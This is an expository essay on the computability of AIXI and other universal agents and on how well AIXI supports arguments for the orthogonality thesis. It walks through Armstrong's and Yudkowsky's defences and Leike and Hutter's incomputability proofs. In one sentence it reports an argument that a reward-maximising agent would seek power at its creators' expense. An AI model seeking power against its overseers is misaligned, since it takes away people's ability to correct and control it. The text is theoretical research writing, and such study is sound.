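# Computability limits on the goals universal agents can pursue

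## What is a universal agent, and where does its goal sit?

A universal agent is an idealized mathematical agent that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could simulate, without knowing beforehand which one it faces. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts the results of its actions with a weighted mixture of every hypothesis that a program can express, and it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because no computer can carry out the calculation its formula requires, but it is useful as an upper limit on machine intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, treats AIXI as the best-understood account of what machine intelligence would be in the limit.

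AIXI's formula has a slot for the goal, and one can imagine changing the goal while leaving the rest of the formula alone. This picture underlies a common argument for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Whether the slot can hold every goal is partly a mathematical question, which depends on what programs can compute and where the goal enters the calculation.

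### Programs that halt and programs that do not

Alan Turing described what are now called Turing machines in a paper of 1936–7. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. For each state and each symbol under the reading head, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that any calculation with a step-by-step procedure can be carried out by some Turing machine. The definition allows an endless tape and unlimited time, so a proof that no Turing machine can compute something is a very strong result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, since it covers every computer that anyone could build. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description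 of it as input, and "program" below means that description.

The halting problem is to write a single program that determines whether any given program eventually halts or runs forever. No such program exists. If there were one, called H, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite. When D runs on its own text, it loops forever if H predicts that it halts, and halts if H predicts that it loops forever, so H is wrong either way. Half of the problem is still solvable, because anyone can run a program and wait. If the program halts, they will eventually see it halt, but if it never halts, no amount of waiting will establish that.

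This asymmetry leads to a hierarchy of progressively weaker senses in which a program can find an answer. The lowest level contains the computable quantities. For example, π is computable because a program can print any requested number of its digits and then stop.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below, though the program may never show how close it is. One example is the quantity that is 1 if some program P halts and 0 if it does not. A second program can print 0, run P, and change the 0 to 1 if P halts. The printed number is never too high and is eventually correct, but a reader who sees a 0 cannot tell whether it is final. An upper semicomputable quantity is one that a program can approach from above in the same way.

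A limit computable quantity can be approximated by guesses that move both up and down as they converge to the true value. For example, given two programs P and Q, let the quantity be 1 if P halts and Q runs forever, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can run both programs, starting with a guess of 0, changing it to 1 if P halts, and setting it permanently to 0 if Q halts. The guess changes at most twice, so it always settles on the correct value, but someone who sees a 1 after a billion steps can't rule out that Q will halt later. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) compares this to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any time to give a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to correct if the algorithm has run long enough, but there is no way to tell when it has. Guesses that only rise or only fall would not work for every P and Q. If Q is an endless loop,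 the quantity is 1 exactly when P halts, which can't be approximated from above. If P halts immediately, the quantity is 1 exactly when Q runs forever, which can't be approximated from below.

The arithmetical hierarchy classifies such problems by the quantifiers their definitions need. "P halts" means that there is a step by which P has stopped, and anyone can check a given step. One "there is" in front of a checkable statement makes a problem Sigma-1 (Σ⁰₁ in the papers). "P runs forever" has a "for all" instead, so it is Pi-1. Each further alternation of the two quantifiers raises the number by one, and a problem with both a Sigma-n and a Pi-n definition is Delta-n. Delta-1 problems are the computable ones, and Delta-2 problems are the limit computable ones. A function with numerical values is classified by the question "is the value greater than this fraction?", which makes lower semicomputable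 functions Sigma-1. Leike notes that Delta-2 is the highest level an ordinary Turing machine can approach. The question "does P go on printing symbols forever?" is above that level. It asks whether for every number n there is a step by which P has printed n symbols, which makes it Pi-2, and no program's guesses converge to the right answer for every P.

### The loop and the environments

An agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent outputs an action, aₜ, and the environment returns a percept, eₜ, made up of an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the history, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, represents the agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes, each machine writing on the tape that the other reads. In Leike's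 example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and packets sent over a network, the observations come from cameras and other sensors, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. In this model the agent is outside the world it acts on, but a real robot is part of its world, and Leike grants that the model is then often false.

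An environment, written ν, gives the probability of any sequence of percepts for any sequence of actions. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that are "lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures". "Chronological" means that a percept cannot depend on later actions. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program approaches each probability from below. "Semimeasure" means that the probabilities of a sequence's possible continuations may add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself.

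The halting problem makes that last condition unavoidable. Consider a machine that reads random coin flips and prints symbols as it goes. The probability that its output begins with a given string is lower semicomputable, because a program can try all sequences of flips in parallel and, each time one suffices to print the string, add its probability to a running total. Conversely, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), it is an established result of algorithmic information theory that every lower semicomputable semimeasure corresponds to some such machine. Now suppose the machine prints 1 if the first flip is heads, and if it is tails, runs a program P and prints 0 only once P has halted. If P halts, 1 and 0 each have probability one half. If P never halts, 1 still has probability one half but 0 has probability zero, so the probabilities sum to only one half. Determining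 whether this machine defines a proper probability distribution therefore requires determining whether P halts.

An agent that considers every hypothesis must be able to list them, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that no algorithm can pick out the programs whose probabilities sum to one. The list must therefore include programs whose probabilities sum to less than one. The missing probability, which they call the semimeasure loss, can be read literally as the chance that the interaction ends there, which some authors describe as the agent's death. It can also be read as ignorance about what comes next, because the hypothesis has merely stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death.

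One repair, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to one and keep their ratios, but the universal mixture described below is then only limit computable. A more thorough repair keeps only the contribution of programs that print forever. Leike proves that, for at least one choice of universal machine, the resulting mixture is not even limit computable, which fits the fact that "does P print forever?" is a Pi-2 question.

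### The universal mixture

The agent needs a starting weight for each hypothesis, and AIXI assigns these by adapting the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Simpler hypotheses get more weight. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a million 1s has a tiny K because a short loop prints it, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million. Each environment ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. The weights add up to at most one because the programs that count towards K form a code in which no program is the beginning of another.

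Solomonoff's own prior is constructed differently, but Leike treats the two constructions as equivalent. It gives a string the probability that a universal machine prints it, or something that begins with it, when the machine's program consists of random bits. A program of length n occurs with probability 2^(−n), so short programs contribute the most, but every program that produces the string contributes something.

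For an agent that acts, the mixture is

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

where the double bar separates the percepts, whose probability is in question, from the actions, which the agent supplies. Learning needs no extra machinery. As percepts come in, each hypothesis's share of the total shrinks or grows with the probability it gave to them, and a hypothesis that had ruled out what happened drops to zero. For pure prediction this works extremely well. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, cite the bound: if a predictor that knew the true computable source would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a term of the order of the square root of E. An acting agent gets a weaker assurance. It comes to estimate correctly the value of the policy it follows, Leike shows, but it may never discover the value of actions it does not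 take.

The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, so it is one of its own hypotheses. AIXI, the agent that uses ξ, is not lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses exclude every world that contains another AIXI.

### Choosing the best action

Rewards that go on forever can add up to infinity, which would make policies impossible to compare. A discount function prevents this by multiplying the reward at each step t by a factor γₜ, where the factors have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, γₜ = γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, 99 per cent of the remaining weight at any step falls within the next 44 steps. The standard assumptions also include rewards between 0 and 1 and finite sets of actions and percepts. Under these conditions, a best policy always exists.

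The value of a policy π, before anything has happened, is then

V(π) = Σ over steps t, and over histories h of length t, of γₜ · rₜ · ξ(h; π)

and AIXI is the policy for which V is largest, or any one of them if several tie. Here h runs through every possible history of t steps, rₜ is the reward in the last percept of h, γₜ is the discount for that step, and ξ(h; π) is the probability that h occurs when π chooses the actions and ξ supplies the percepts. Part-way through an interaction the same sum runs over continuations of the actual history, divided by the probability of that history and by the discount that remains. Since each reward counts in proportion to the probability of getting that far, missing probability counts as no reward. Wyeth and Hutter observe that this matches a world in which the agent may die and collect zero forever after.

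If a specific environment ν replaces ξ in the formula, the optimal agent is called AINU, or AIMU when ν is a proper probability measure. AIXI is therefore AINU with ν set to the universal mixture ξ.

A toy case can be worked by hand. There are two actions, left and right, and two steps, with discounts 1 and 0.9 and nothing afterwards. The observations are empty, so a percept is just a reward. Pretend that only two environments exist, A with a K of one bit and B with a K of two (real ones would be far longer):

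| Environment | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the agent starts with left, both environments return 0.4, which contributes (1/2 + 1/4) × 0.4 = 0.30 and leaves the weights unchanged. At the second step, left is again worth 0.30 and right is worth 1/4 × 1 = 0.25, so left is better. The total is 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.57.

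If AIXI starts with right, the first step contributes only 0.25, but AIXI can then tell the environments apart from the percept. If the percept is 0, only A remains possible, and the best next action is left, which contributes 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.20. If it is 1, only B remains possible, and the best next action is right, which contributes 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The total is 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.20 + 0.25) = 0.655, so AIXI goes right.

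An agent that looked one step ahead would go left, since 0.30 beats 0.25. AIXI goes right despite the lower expected reward at the first step, because of what it will know at the second. The calculation alternates between a maximum where the agent moves and a weighted sum where the environment does, out to the horizon, and has no term that rewards curiosity as such. It treats leaky hypotheses the same way. Suppose B stops producing output once the agent has gone right, as a program stuck in a loop would. The total for right then loses the 0.25 from the second step and falls to 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.43, so AIXI goes left.

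### Two places for the goal

A and B differ only in the reward for going right, so by going right the agent learned a fact about its reward rule. The same holds for AIXI in general. AIXI maximises the sum of the numbers that arrive in a certain part of the percept, but the unknown environment, ν, determines what makes those numbers high or low. Genewein and colleagues therefore describe each hypothesis as a combination of a world's dynamics and a reward function. AIXI starts with more weight on simple reward functions than on complex ones and revises these weights as rewards come in.

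Hutter chose this arrangement on purpose. He argues that AI designers usually know neither the environment the system will work in nor the utility function that captures what they want, but they can still react to what it does. In his scheme humans will eventually be part of the environment, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". The drawback is that the agent pursues the reward signal itself, whatever people meant by it. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2022 argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne that such an agent would arguably seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it.

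The other place for a goal is the formula itself. Wyeth and Hutter replace the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each whole history, and define the agent as the policy with the highest expected u under the same mixture. Percepts then need no reward part. The discounted sum is one possible u among many. Their construction covers utility functions that are continuous, a condition that limits how much the distant future can matter.

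In the toy case, changing only u can reverse the agent's first move. Suppose A, B, their weights and the numbers they return stay the same, but the numbers now serve only as signals, and u is 1 if the second signal is lower than the first and 0 otherwise. Going left and then right succeeds in A, where the signal falls from 0.4 to 0, and fails in B, where it rises to 1, so the value is 1/2. Going right first can succeed only in B, where going left next lowers the signal from 1 to 0.4, so the value is 1/4. The agent now starts with left, although its predictions and search are the same as before.

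Plugging in a goal therefore works differently for the two agents. With standard AIXI, the formula stays the same, but someone has to arrange for rewards to follow the goal, and the agent must learn the rule from the rewards it gets. An agent with a utility function has the goal from the start. But every policy evaluation then uses u, and u must assign a value to every history, including those that end after a few steps if missing probability is interpreted as death. If u is incomputable, its incomputability adds to the difficulties ξ already causes.

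## Which arguments for orthogonality assume that any goal can be plugged in?

The standard wording of the orthogonality thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent can therefore be very intelligent in this sense while wanting something that strikes us as pointless. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

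Bostrom's claim is about which agents are logically possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Much of his defence responds to the suspicion that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover moral truths and feel bound to act on them. He argues that even if such truths exist, an agent might reason flawlessly about means and ends and still lack some other faculty needed to grasp them. He spends only one sentence on whether the same planning ability can work for every goal, saying that intelligent search for the best plans can go on "in the service of any goal". Two other defences of the thesis try to support this claim with idealised agents.

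### Armstrong's argument from AIXI

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published the better-known of these arguments in 2013. The thesis defended by Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, is narrower than Bostrom's: highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He leaves lower levels of intelligence aside because it is always possible to make an agent stupider. For the purely theoretical case, he asks only that for each goal there be some algorithm of high intelligence that someone could implement in theory, at whatever cost. His argument that there is one takes a single paragraph, which comes down to this:

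1. A designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, by rewarding the agent when it reaches states of the world that the goal favours and withholding the reward otherwise.
2. Among agents that maximise a reward signal, AIXI is the best in theory. It is more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant.
3. AIXI is incomputable, but computable variants, such as AIXItl and Gödel machines, approximate its efficiency.
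4. These methods work for whatever reward signal anyone plugs into them.
5. So in the extreme theoretical case, the orthogonality thesis seems true.

The word "measurable" in premise 1 matters a good deal. Armstrong acknowledges in a footnote that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, such as how a symbol inside a machine comes to refer to something outside it, but he sets them aside.

Premise 2 rests on Hutter's work, but Hutter is a little more careful. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he writes that AIXI could learn any learnable task, and "likely better so than any other unbiased agent". An unbiased agent starts without special knowledge of its environment. An agent with such knowledge can beat AIXI, and AIMU, which knows the true environment from the start, never does worse than AIXI in that environment.

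Premise 3 matters more than it seems to. Armstrong asked for an algorithm that someone could implement in theory, and AIXI isn't one. Hutter calls it "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Only the computable variants could meet Armstrong's standard. Hutter constructed one, AIXItl, which is limited to programs of length l that run for time t, and he argues that it is more intelligent than any other agent within the same limits. Its computation time is roughly t × 2^l, so with programs of 100 bits it takes about 10³⁰ times as long as t. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a program that rewrites its own code when it finds a proof that the change would be an improvement.

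Armstrong also argues for orthogonality without relying on AIXI. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe, with as much computing power as we like and a decent grasp of physics, that predicts the future and advises an obedient agent inside. Given any measurable goal, the pair would pursue it extremely well. To get from these impossible agents to ones that could exist in our world, he supposes that an AIXI-like super-agent designs a bounded agent with the same goal.

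### What changed between the draft and the published paper

Armstrong made a bolder version of the argument in an earlier draft, also titled *General purpose intelligence*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012. He treats any goal as equivalent to maximising a utility function. A moral system made of rules, for example, can become a function whose value is 1 for an agent that never decides wrongly and 0 for any other. On this view, AIXI is the best utility maximiser, it and its variants work for "whatever utility function is plugged into them", and the orthogonality thesis "seems trivially true".

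A commenter replied that this was false because AIXI, as defined, maximises a reward channel in its sensory input and cannot simply take a utility function over the outside world. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction and said he would see what he could rescue. The published paper changes "any goal" to "any measurable goal", replaces the utility function with a reward signal, and drops the word "trivially".

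The draft thus puts the goal in the agent's formula, while the published paper leaves it to external rewards. The draft's wording suggests more mathematical support than it had. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) believe they are the first to rigorously formulate a general class of utility functions for such agents and define the optimal policies for it. They require the functions to be continuous, so even thirteen years after the draft, the swap had been proved only under that condition.

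Later in the published paper, Armstrong returns to the utility function when he discusses human-level AIs. He says the thesis would be trivially true if designers built an AI around an explicitly programmed utility function, since they could substitute another function. But he points out that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no such part to replace, so he looks for arguments that don't depend on one.

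Some arguments for orthogonality don't assume that any goal can be plugged in. One starts from the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. Armstrong argues that if a human has had some goal, we could in principle build an AI with the same goal, if only by copying that person's brain. A limit on AIXI would not affect this argument, because a physical agent has already held the goal.

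His argument from oracles comes closer to assuming that any goal can be plugged in. An oracle is a superintelligent system that answers questions accurately. If it is connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI can ask what each action would lead to and pick the one that best serves G. The argument doesn't need a formula with a replaceable part, but the human-level AI must still be able to tell which predicted outcomes serve G better.

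### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

The other defence is *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others wrote for Arbital and that the Alignment Forum now hosts. *Orthogonality Thesis* states the claim in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, if a goal such as making paperclips is tractable, there is a possible agent that pursues it. In the strong form, this agent also need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. It faces no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, or as Yudkowsky puts it, agents are "as tractable as their goals".

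He explains tractability by imagining that rich aliens offer to pay us for results. If they paid a million dollars per paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a policy would produce, or searching for a policy that produced many. The strong form of the thesis is that an agent that simply wants paperclips can be at least as good at making them as we would be if the aliens paid us.

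The money would not help with some goals, such as making the SHA512 hash of a digitised description of the quantum state of the universe equal 0 as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that turns any digital file into a scrambled string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a file that yields a desired string. So we would have no idea which actions made a state whose description has the right hash more likely.

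A short program can calculate the hash of any file, so a program given the digitised state could score the goal. The goal is hopeless because the search is hopeless, which is a different problem from having an incomputable score. Yudkowsky does not discuss incomputable scores separately. Goals with such scores are not necessarily extreme cases of intractability, because his test is whether we could find good policies if someone paid us, and we might be able to do that without ever being able to compute the exact score.

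Yudkowsky limits the clause in another way, so that the thesis is not true by definition. Only the difficulty of finding outward actions that achieve a goal counts as the goal's own. If an agent had special trouble ensuring that it kept wanting paperclips, or building a successor that wanted them, this would count as evidence against the thesis.

The article comes closest to premise 4 when it appeals to formulas for agents with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky writes that we can exhibit such formulas for agents larger than their environments "that optimize any given goal", and that orthogonality is "visibly true" of these agents. He also cites work on tiling agents, which can approve changes to themselves or build successors without losing their goals. The most recent designs he knew of in early 2017 all had "a free choice of utility function", and their computing time grew roughly doubly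 exponentially with the size of the propositions they considered.

He infers that anyone who thinks all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must believe that researchers can reduce the computation needed by agents that protect life but not by agents that make paperclips. He knows of no reason to expect such a difference. But an agent with a definite running time is a program, so it can be given any utility function that a program can handle, but no others.

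### The goals that defenders leave out

None of these writers defends the thesis for literally every goal. Armstrong says outright that the thesis is false if one takes it literally. Between them they set aside several kinds of goal:

| Goals set aside | Defender | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex to hold or check | Bostrom, Armstrong | A goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe |
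| About the agent's own intelligence | Bostrom, Armstrong | "I want to be much less efficient!" |
| Contradictory | Yudkowsky | Making the number of apples on a table both even and odd |
| Intractable | Yudkowsky | The hash of the universe |
| Tied to a way of thinking | Yudkowsky | Making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips |

Bostrom worries that a very unintelligent system may not have the memory for complex motives, while Armstrong's worry about complexity applies to any agent. Armstrong would also exclude a goal if the agent needed twenty years to work out what it was each time it checked.

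Both writers doubt that an agent that wanted to be stupid would stay intelligent for long, and Armstrong doubts that it would have become intelligent in the first place. He also gives a mathematical example of a goal that refers to intelligence, in which an agent wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement for a consistent system of reasoning is a true sentence that the system cannot prove, so each time the agent became more intelligent, its goal would be to prove a new statement that it could not prove.

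Armstrong and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the orthogonality thesis covers impossible goals. Armstrong includes them, and says that constructing a disproof of a basic rule of classical logic is a perfectly good goal for an intelligent agent. The agent would turn it into the task of proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Yudkowsky excludes contradictory goals from the thesis because no agent can optimise them.

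Goals that are easy to state but impossible to check are a less clear case. No general method can confirm that an agent has achieved the goal "write down only programs that run forever", because such a method would solve the halting problem. Armstrong's limits on complexity do not exclude this goal, since it is easy to read and only its success is hard to check. Nor is it contradictory, since an agent could satisfy it by writing down a single endless loop.

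### What a computability result would have to show

In the draft, Armstrong wrote that we can take the theoretical case as established until someone produces a goal G with strong arguments that no efficient algorithm could pursue it. Computability theory is a natural place to look for such a G. But the thesis is that each goal has at least one suitable agent. Yudkowsky stresses this when he concedes that AIXI-tl can care only about its sense data. A proof that AIXI cannot pursue G would remove one argument for the thesis, but the thesis would fail only if no possible agent were suited to G.

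A simple counting argument rules out "any goal" in the strictest sense. A commenter on the draft pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of the states of the world, there are uncountably many goals. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so we could put them all in a numbered list, but no such list could contain every ranking. Nearly all goals therefore have no program that expresses them, though nobody could state those goals individually either. The commenter suggested that defenders of orthogonality instead need a claim about scaling up: if an agent with goal G is possible, then so is a much more intelligent agent with goal G.

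The incomputability of AIXI does not by itself damage Armstrong's argument, because he concedes it in premise 3. A theorem about how far AIXI is from computable would matter if it also ruled out computable agents that come close to AIXI's performance. Another commenter doubted that AIXItl or Gödel machines would be intelligent even with unlimited resources. If that is right, the argument no longer provides an algorithm that anyone could implement. Premise 2 is vulnerable on a different point, the sense in which AIXI is "best", which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) addresses.

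Results about incomputable goals bear on premise 1, which pairs goals with rewards. If no program can measure whether a goal is being met, no computable device can issue the right rewards. Armstrong can answer that such a goal isn't measurable, but each goal he excludes this way narrows his conclusion. The rule-following goal from his draft is a borderline case. If the agent lives forever, a wrong decision shows up at some step, but no step confirms that all its decisions will be correct. Whether that counts as measurable depends on how exact the measurement has to be.

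Premise 4, that the methods work for any signal one plugs in, is the most exposed to theorems about particular kinds of goal. Other descriptions of AIXI include a computability condition that Armstrong leaves out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter's definition applies when the environment and the utility function are both Turing-computable, and *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) says that AIXI maximises "an arbitrary computable reward function". The standard agent has a similar restriction built in, because AIXI can only consider reward rules that belong to one of its lower semicomputable environments.

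If the goal is a utility function in the formula, premise 4 can fail in further ways. The agent chooses by comparing expected utilities, which it can't do if the sums that define them don't converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) deals with that problem. Even when every policy has a value, it may be that every policy has a better one, so that none is best.

A critic could refute Yudkowsky's strong form without refuting Armstrong's theoretical argument or finding a tractable goal that no agent can pursue. It would be enough to show that agents face extra difficulty in pursuing some tractable goals, beyond the difficulty of achieving them, or that capable agents have reason to abandon such goals, as Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*.

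## How far from computable is AIXI when its goal is reward?

Armstrong concedes that AIXI is incomputable, and his argument for orthogonality relies on programs that approximate it. Whether such programs can exist depends on how incomputable AIXI is. For years Hutter described AIXI's incomputability as mild. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he called AIXI's actions "still approximable", and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* described them as limit computable, which would mean that a program's successive guesses at AIXI's next action always settle on the right one.

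Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI, as Hutter had defined it, can fail to be limit computable. An agent with a corrected formula for expected reward is limit computable, provided it may fall short of the best possible value by some small amount, ε. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) reworks these results for a journal, which published them in 2018. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, since an ideal that no program can approximate is useless to people building real agents.

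The difficulty comes from AIXI's predictions, from ties between actions, and from the way Hutter originally added up rewards.

### Predictions

Solomonoff's prior, M, is lower semicomputable, because a program can keep a running total of the weights of the programs that print a given string. But M is not computable, and the proof uses an argument that also applies to AIXI. Suppose a program could compute M. Another program could then print a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the symbol with the lower probability under M. Each symbol at least halves the probability of the sequence, so after t symbols it is at most 2^(−t). However, a program prints the sequence, so one of the hypotheses in M predicts it perfectly and keeps its full starting weight. If that weight is 2^(−50), the sequence's probability can never fall below 2^(−50). This contradicts the first bound, which puts the probability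 at or below 2^(−51) after 51 symbols.

The predicted probability that string x continues with y is M(xy)/M(x). A program can only approximate M(xy) and M(x) from below, so its estimate of the fraction can rise or fall as it runs. Suppose the running total for x is 0.010 and the total for x followed by a 1 is 0.006, so the estimate for a 1 is 0.6. If the program then finds another 0.002 of weight for x followed by a 0, the total for x becomes 0.012 and the estimate falls to 0.5. If it later finds another 0.004 for x followed by a 1, the estimate rises to 0.010/0.016, or 0.625. The estimate still converges, because both totals converge and M(x) is never zero.

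Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no method can approach these fractions from one side only. Their journal version uses a shorter proof by Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose a program could approach the fractions from below. It could then extend a string until it had confirmed that the next symbol is a 0 with probability at least one half, write a 1 instead, and repeat this forever. The search always succeeds, because the probability of another 0 gets close to one after enough 0s in a row. The resulting sequence is computable, so Solomonoff's method should eventually predict every symbol with near certainty. But the sequence contains infinitely many 1s that each had at most a one-half probability.

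AIXI's mixture, ξ, is in the same position as M, partly because of the missing probability described earlier. If the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to a known total, lower bounds on some of them give upper bounds on the others. For example, if a 0 has a probability of at least 0.3, a 1 has a probability of at most 0.7. An environment that is lower semicomputable and a proper probability measure is therefore computable. With ξ, some of the probability may not go to any percept, so the lower bounds may not give tight upper bounds on the other probabilities.

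Planning does not make this any worse. The value of an action is also a fraction, the expected future reward divided by the probability of the history so far. Rewards are never negative, so a program's estimate of the numerator can only rise as it finds more probability or looks further ahead. Choosing the best action at every future step preserves this, because the maximum of several rising estimates also rises. Leike and Hutter conclude that the best achievable value is limit computable for every environment in AIXI's class, including ξ.

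### Ties between actions

An agent has to use these values to choose a single action. If going left is worth 0.61 and going right is worth 0.58, the guess for left eventually stays higher, so a program that always picks the action with the higher guess settles on left. If both are worth exactly 0.6, either action would do, but the guesses may overtake each other forever, so the program may never stop switching. A rule such as "go left in a tie" helps only if the program can recognise a tie.

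Leike and Hutter show that breaking ties between actions by a fixed rule gives an optimal policy at most one level above the values in the arithmetical hierarchy. So if the values are limit computable (Delta-2), there is an optimal policy that is Delta-3. A program could converge to the answers of a Delta-3 problem if it could look up the solution to any halting problem, which ordinary programs can't do.

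They also give an environment in which ties do add this much difficulty. In simplified form, the environment shows the agent a number that encodes a program P and secretly draws another number, i, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the agent goes right, it gets a reward of 1 at every later step. If it goes left, the environment runs P until P has printed i symbols, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step. If P never prints that many, the environment never responds again.

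If P prints forever, left and right are worth the same. If P stops after 30 symbols, left is worse by the probability that i is greater than 30, about one in a billion. An agent that goes left in ties will go left exactly when P prints forever. Whether P prints forever is a Pi-2 question, so no program's guesses converge to this agent's action for every P.

This depends on the rule for breaking ties. An agent that went right in ties would always go right in this environment, which is optimal and easy to compute. Following the original rule exactly is hard, but it earns the agent no extra reward. Leike and Hutter prove the result only for this specially built environment. They don't show that AIXI itself, using ξ, faces enough ties of this kind to make it as hard.

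Ties stop mattering if the agent may fall slightly short of the best value. A program can keep its current choice until the estimated value of another action is higher by a clear margin. Once the estimates are accurate enough, each switch raises the true value of the chosen action, so the program switches only finitely often. If the margin halves with each step of the interaction, the total loss over an infinite future stays below a chosen ε. Leike and Hutter instead round the values to a finite grid, and prove that there is an ε-optimal policy at the same level as the values, which for ξ means limit computable. They add that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so that the agent's value converges to the best achievable one.

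### Futures that end

The formula for value given earlier counts each reward in proportion to the probability that the interaction gets as far as that reward. Leike and Hutter call it the recursive value. Hutter's original definition for an infinite future, which they call the iterative value, is

W(π) = limit, as m grows, of Σ over histories h of length m: ξ(h; π) · (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ)

Here ξ(h; π) is the probability of the whole history up to step m, and it multiplies every reward in that history, including the early ones. If the environment stops producing percepts at step 10, every longer history has probability zero, so the rewards from the first nine steps add nothing to the value. Only futures that go on forever contribute. Leike and Hutter explain the definition as a natural adaptation of minimax search, which game-playing programs use to look ahead through possible moves. The definition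 causes this problem only because AIXI's hypotheses can stop producing output.

The two formulas can lead to opposite actions. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, say a millionth, and the environment then continues forever with rewards of zero. An agent that maximises the iterative value takes the millionth. In the earlier toy case, where environment B stopped producing output after the agent went right, going right was worth 0.43 in total. The iterative formula also leaves out the reward of 1 that B had already given, so the total drops to 0.18.

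The iterative value is also harder to approximate. The recursive total can only rise as m increases, since looking further ahead only adds rewards. The iterative total can also fall, because the probability that the environment is still running at step m shrinks. Its limit depends on which hypotheses run forever, and that is a Pi-2 question, as it was for the mixture that keeps only programs that print forever. Switching from the recursive to the iterative value therefore raises AIXI's upper bounds by one level.

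With a finite lifetime of m steps, the two definitions lead to the same levels because there is no limit to take. Leike and Hutter had to state the problem carefully in this case, because the best policy for any single value of m is trivially computable. There are only finitely many ways to act over m steps, so the best policy is a finite table, and some program prints it, even if nobody knows which table is the right one. The interesting problem is to compute the best policy when m is an input, and no single program can do this for AIXI for every m.

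### Why no program is AIXI

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine defines its weights, and for both definitions of value. The proof supposes that some program computes AIXI's policy, π, and builds an environment, μ, that uses this program against the agent:

1. At each step μ runs the program for π and compares its output with the agent's action. As long as the two match, μ pays a reward of 0. From the first mismatch onwards, it pays 1 at every step.
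2. Since π is computable, so is μ. It is therefore one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight, w.
3. An agent that follows π in μ never departs from π, so it receives 0 forever.
4. AIXI comes to estimate correctly the value of the policy it follows. Its estimate of what it will get by continuing with π therefore approaches 0, and at some point it falls below w.
5. At that point the agent could do something else. The hypothesis μ has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the total weight is still at least w. If μ is true, departing from π pays 1 at every step. Departing is therefore worth at least w by AIXI's own calculation.
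6. AIXI takes the action with the highest value, so it should depart from π. But π was supposed to be AIXI's policy.

The starting weight w may be as small as 2^(−1000), but this only delays the contradiction. The proof uses no other fact about the weights, so it holds for every universal machine.

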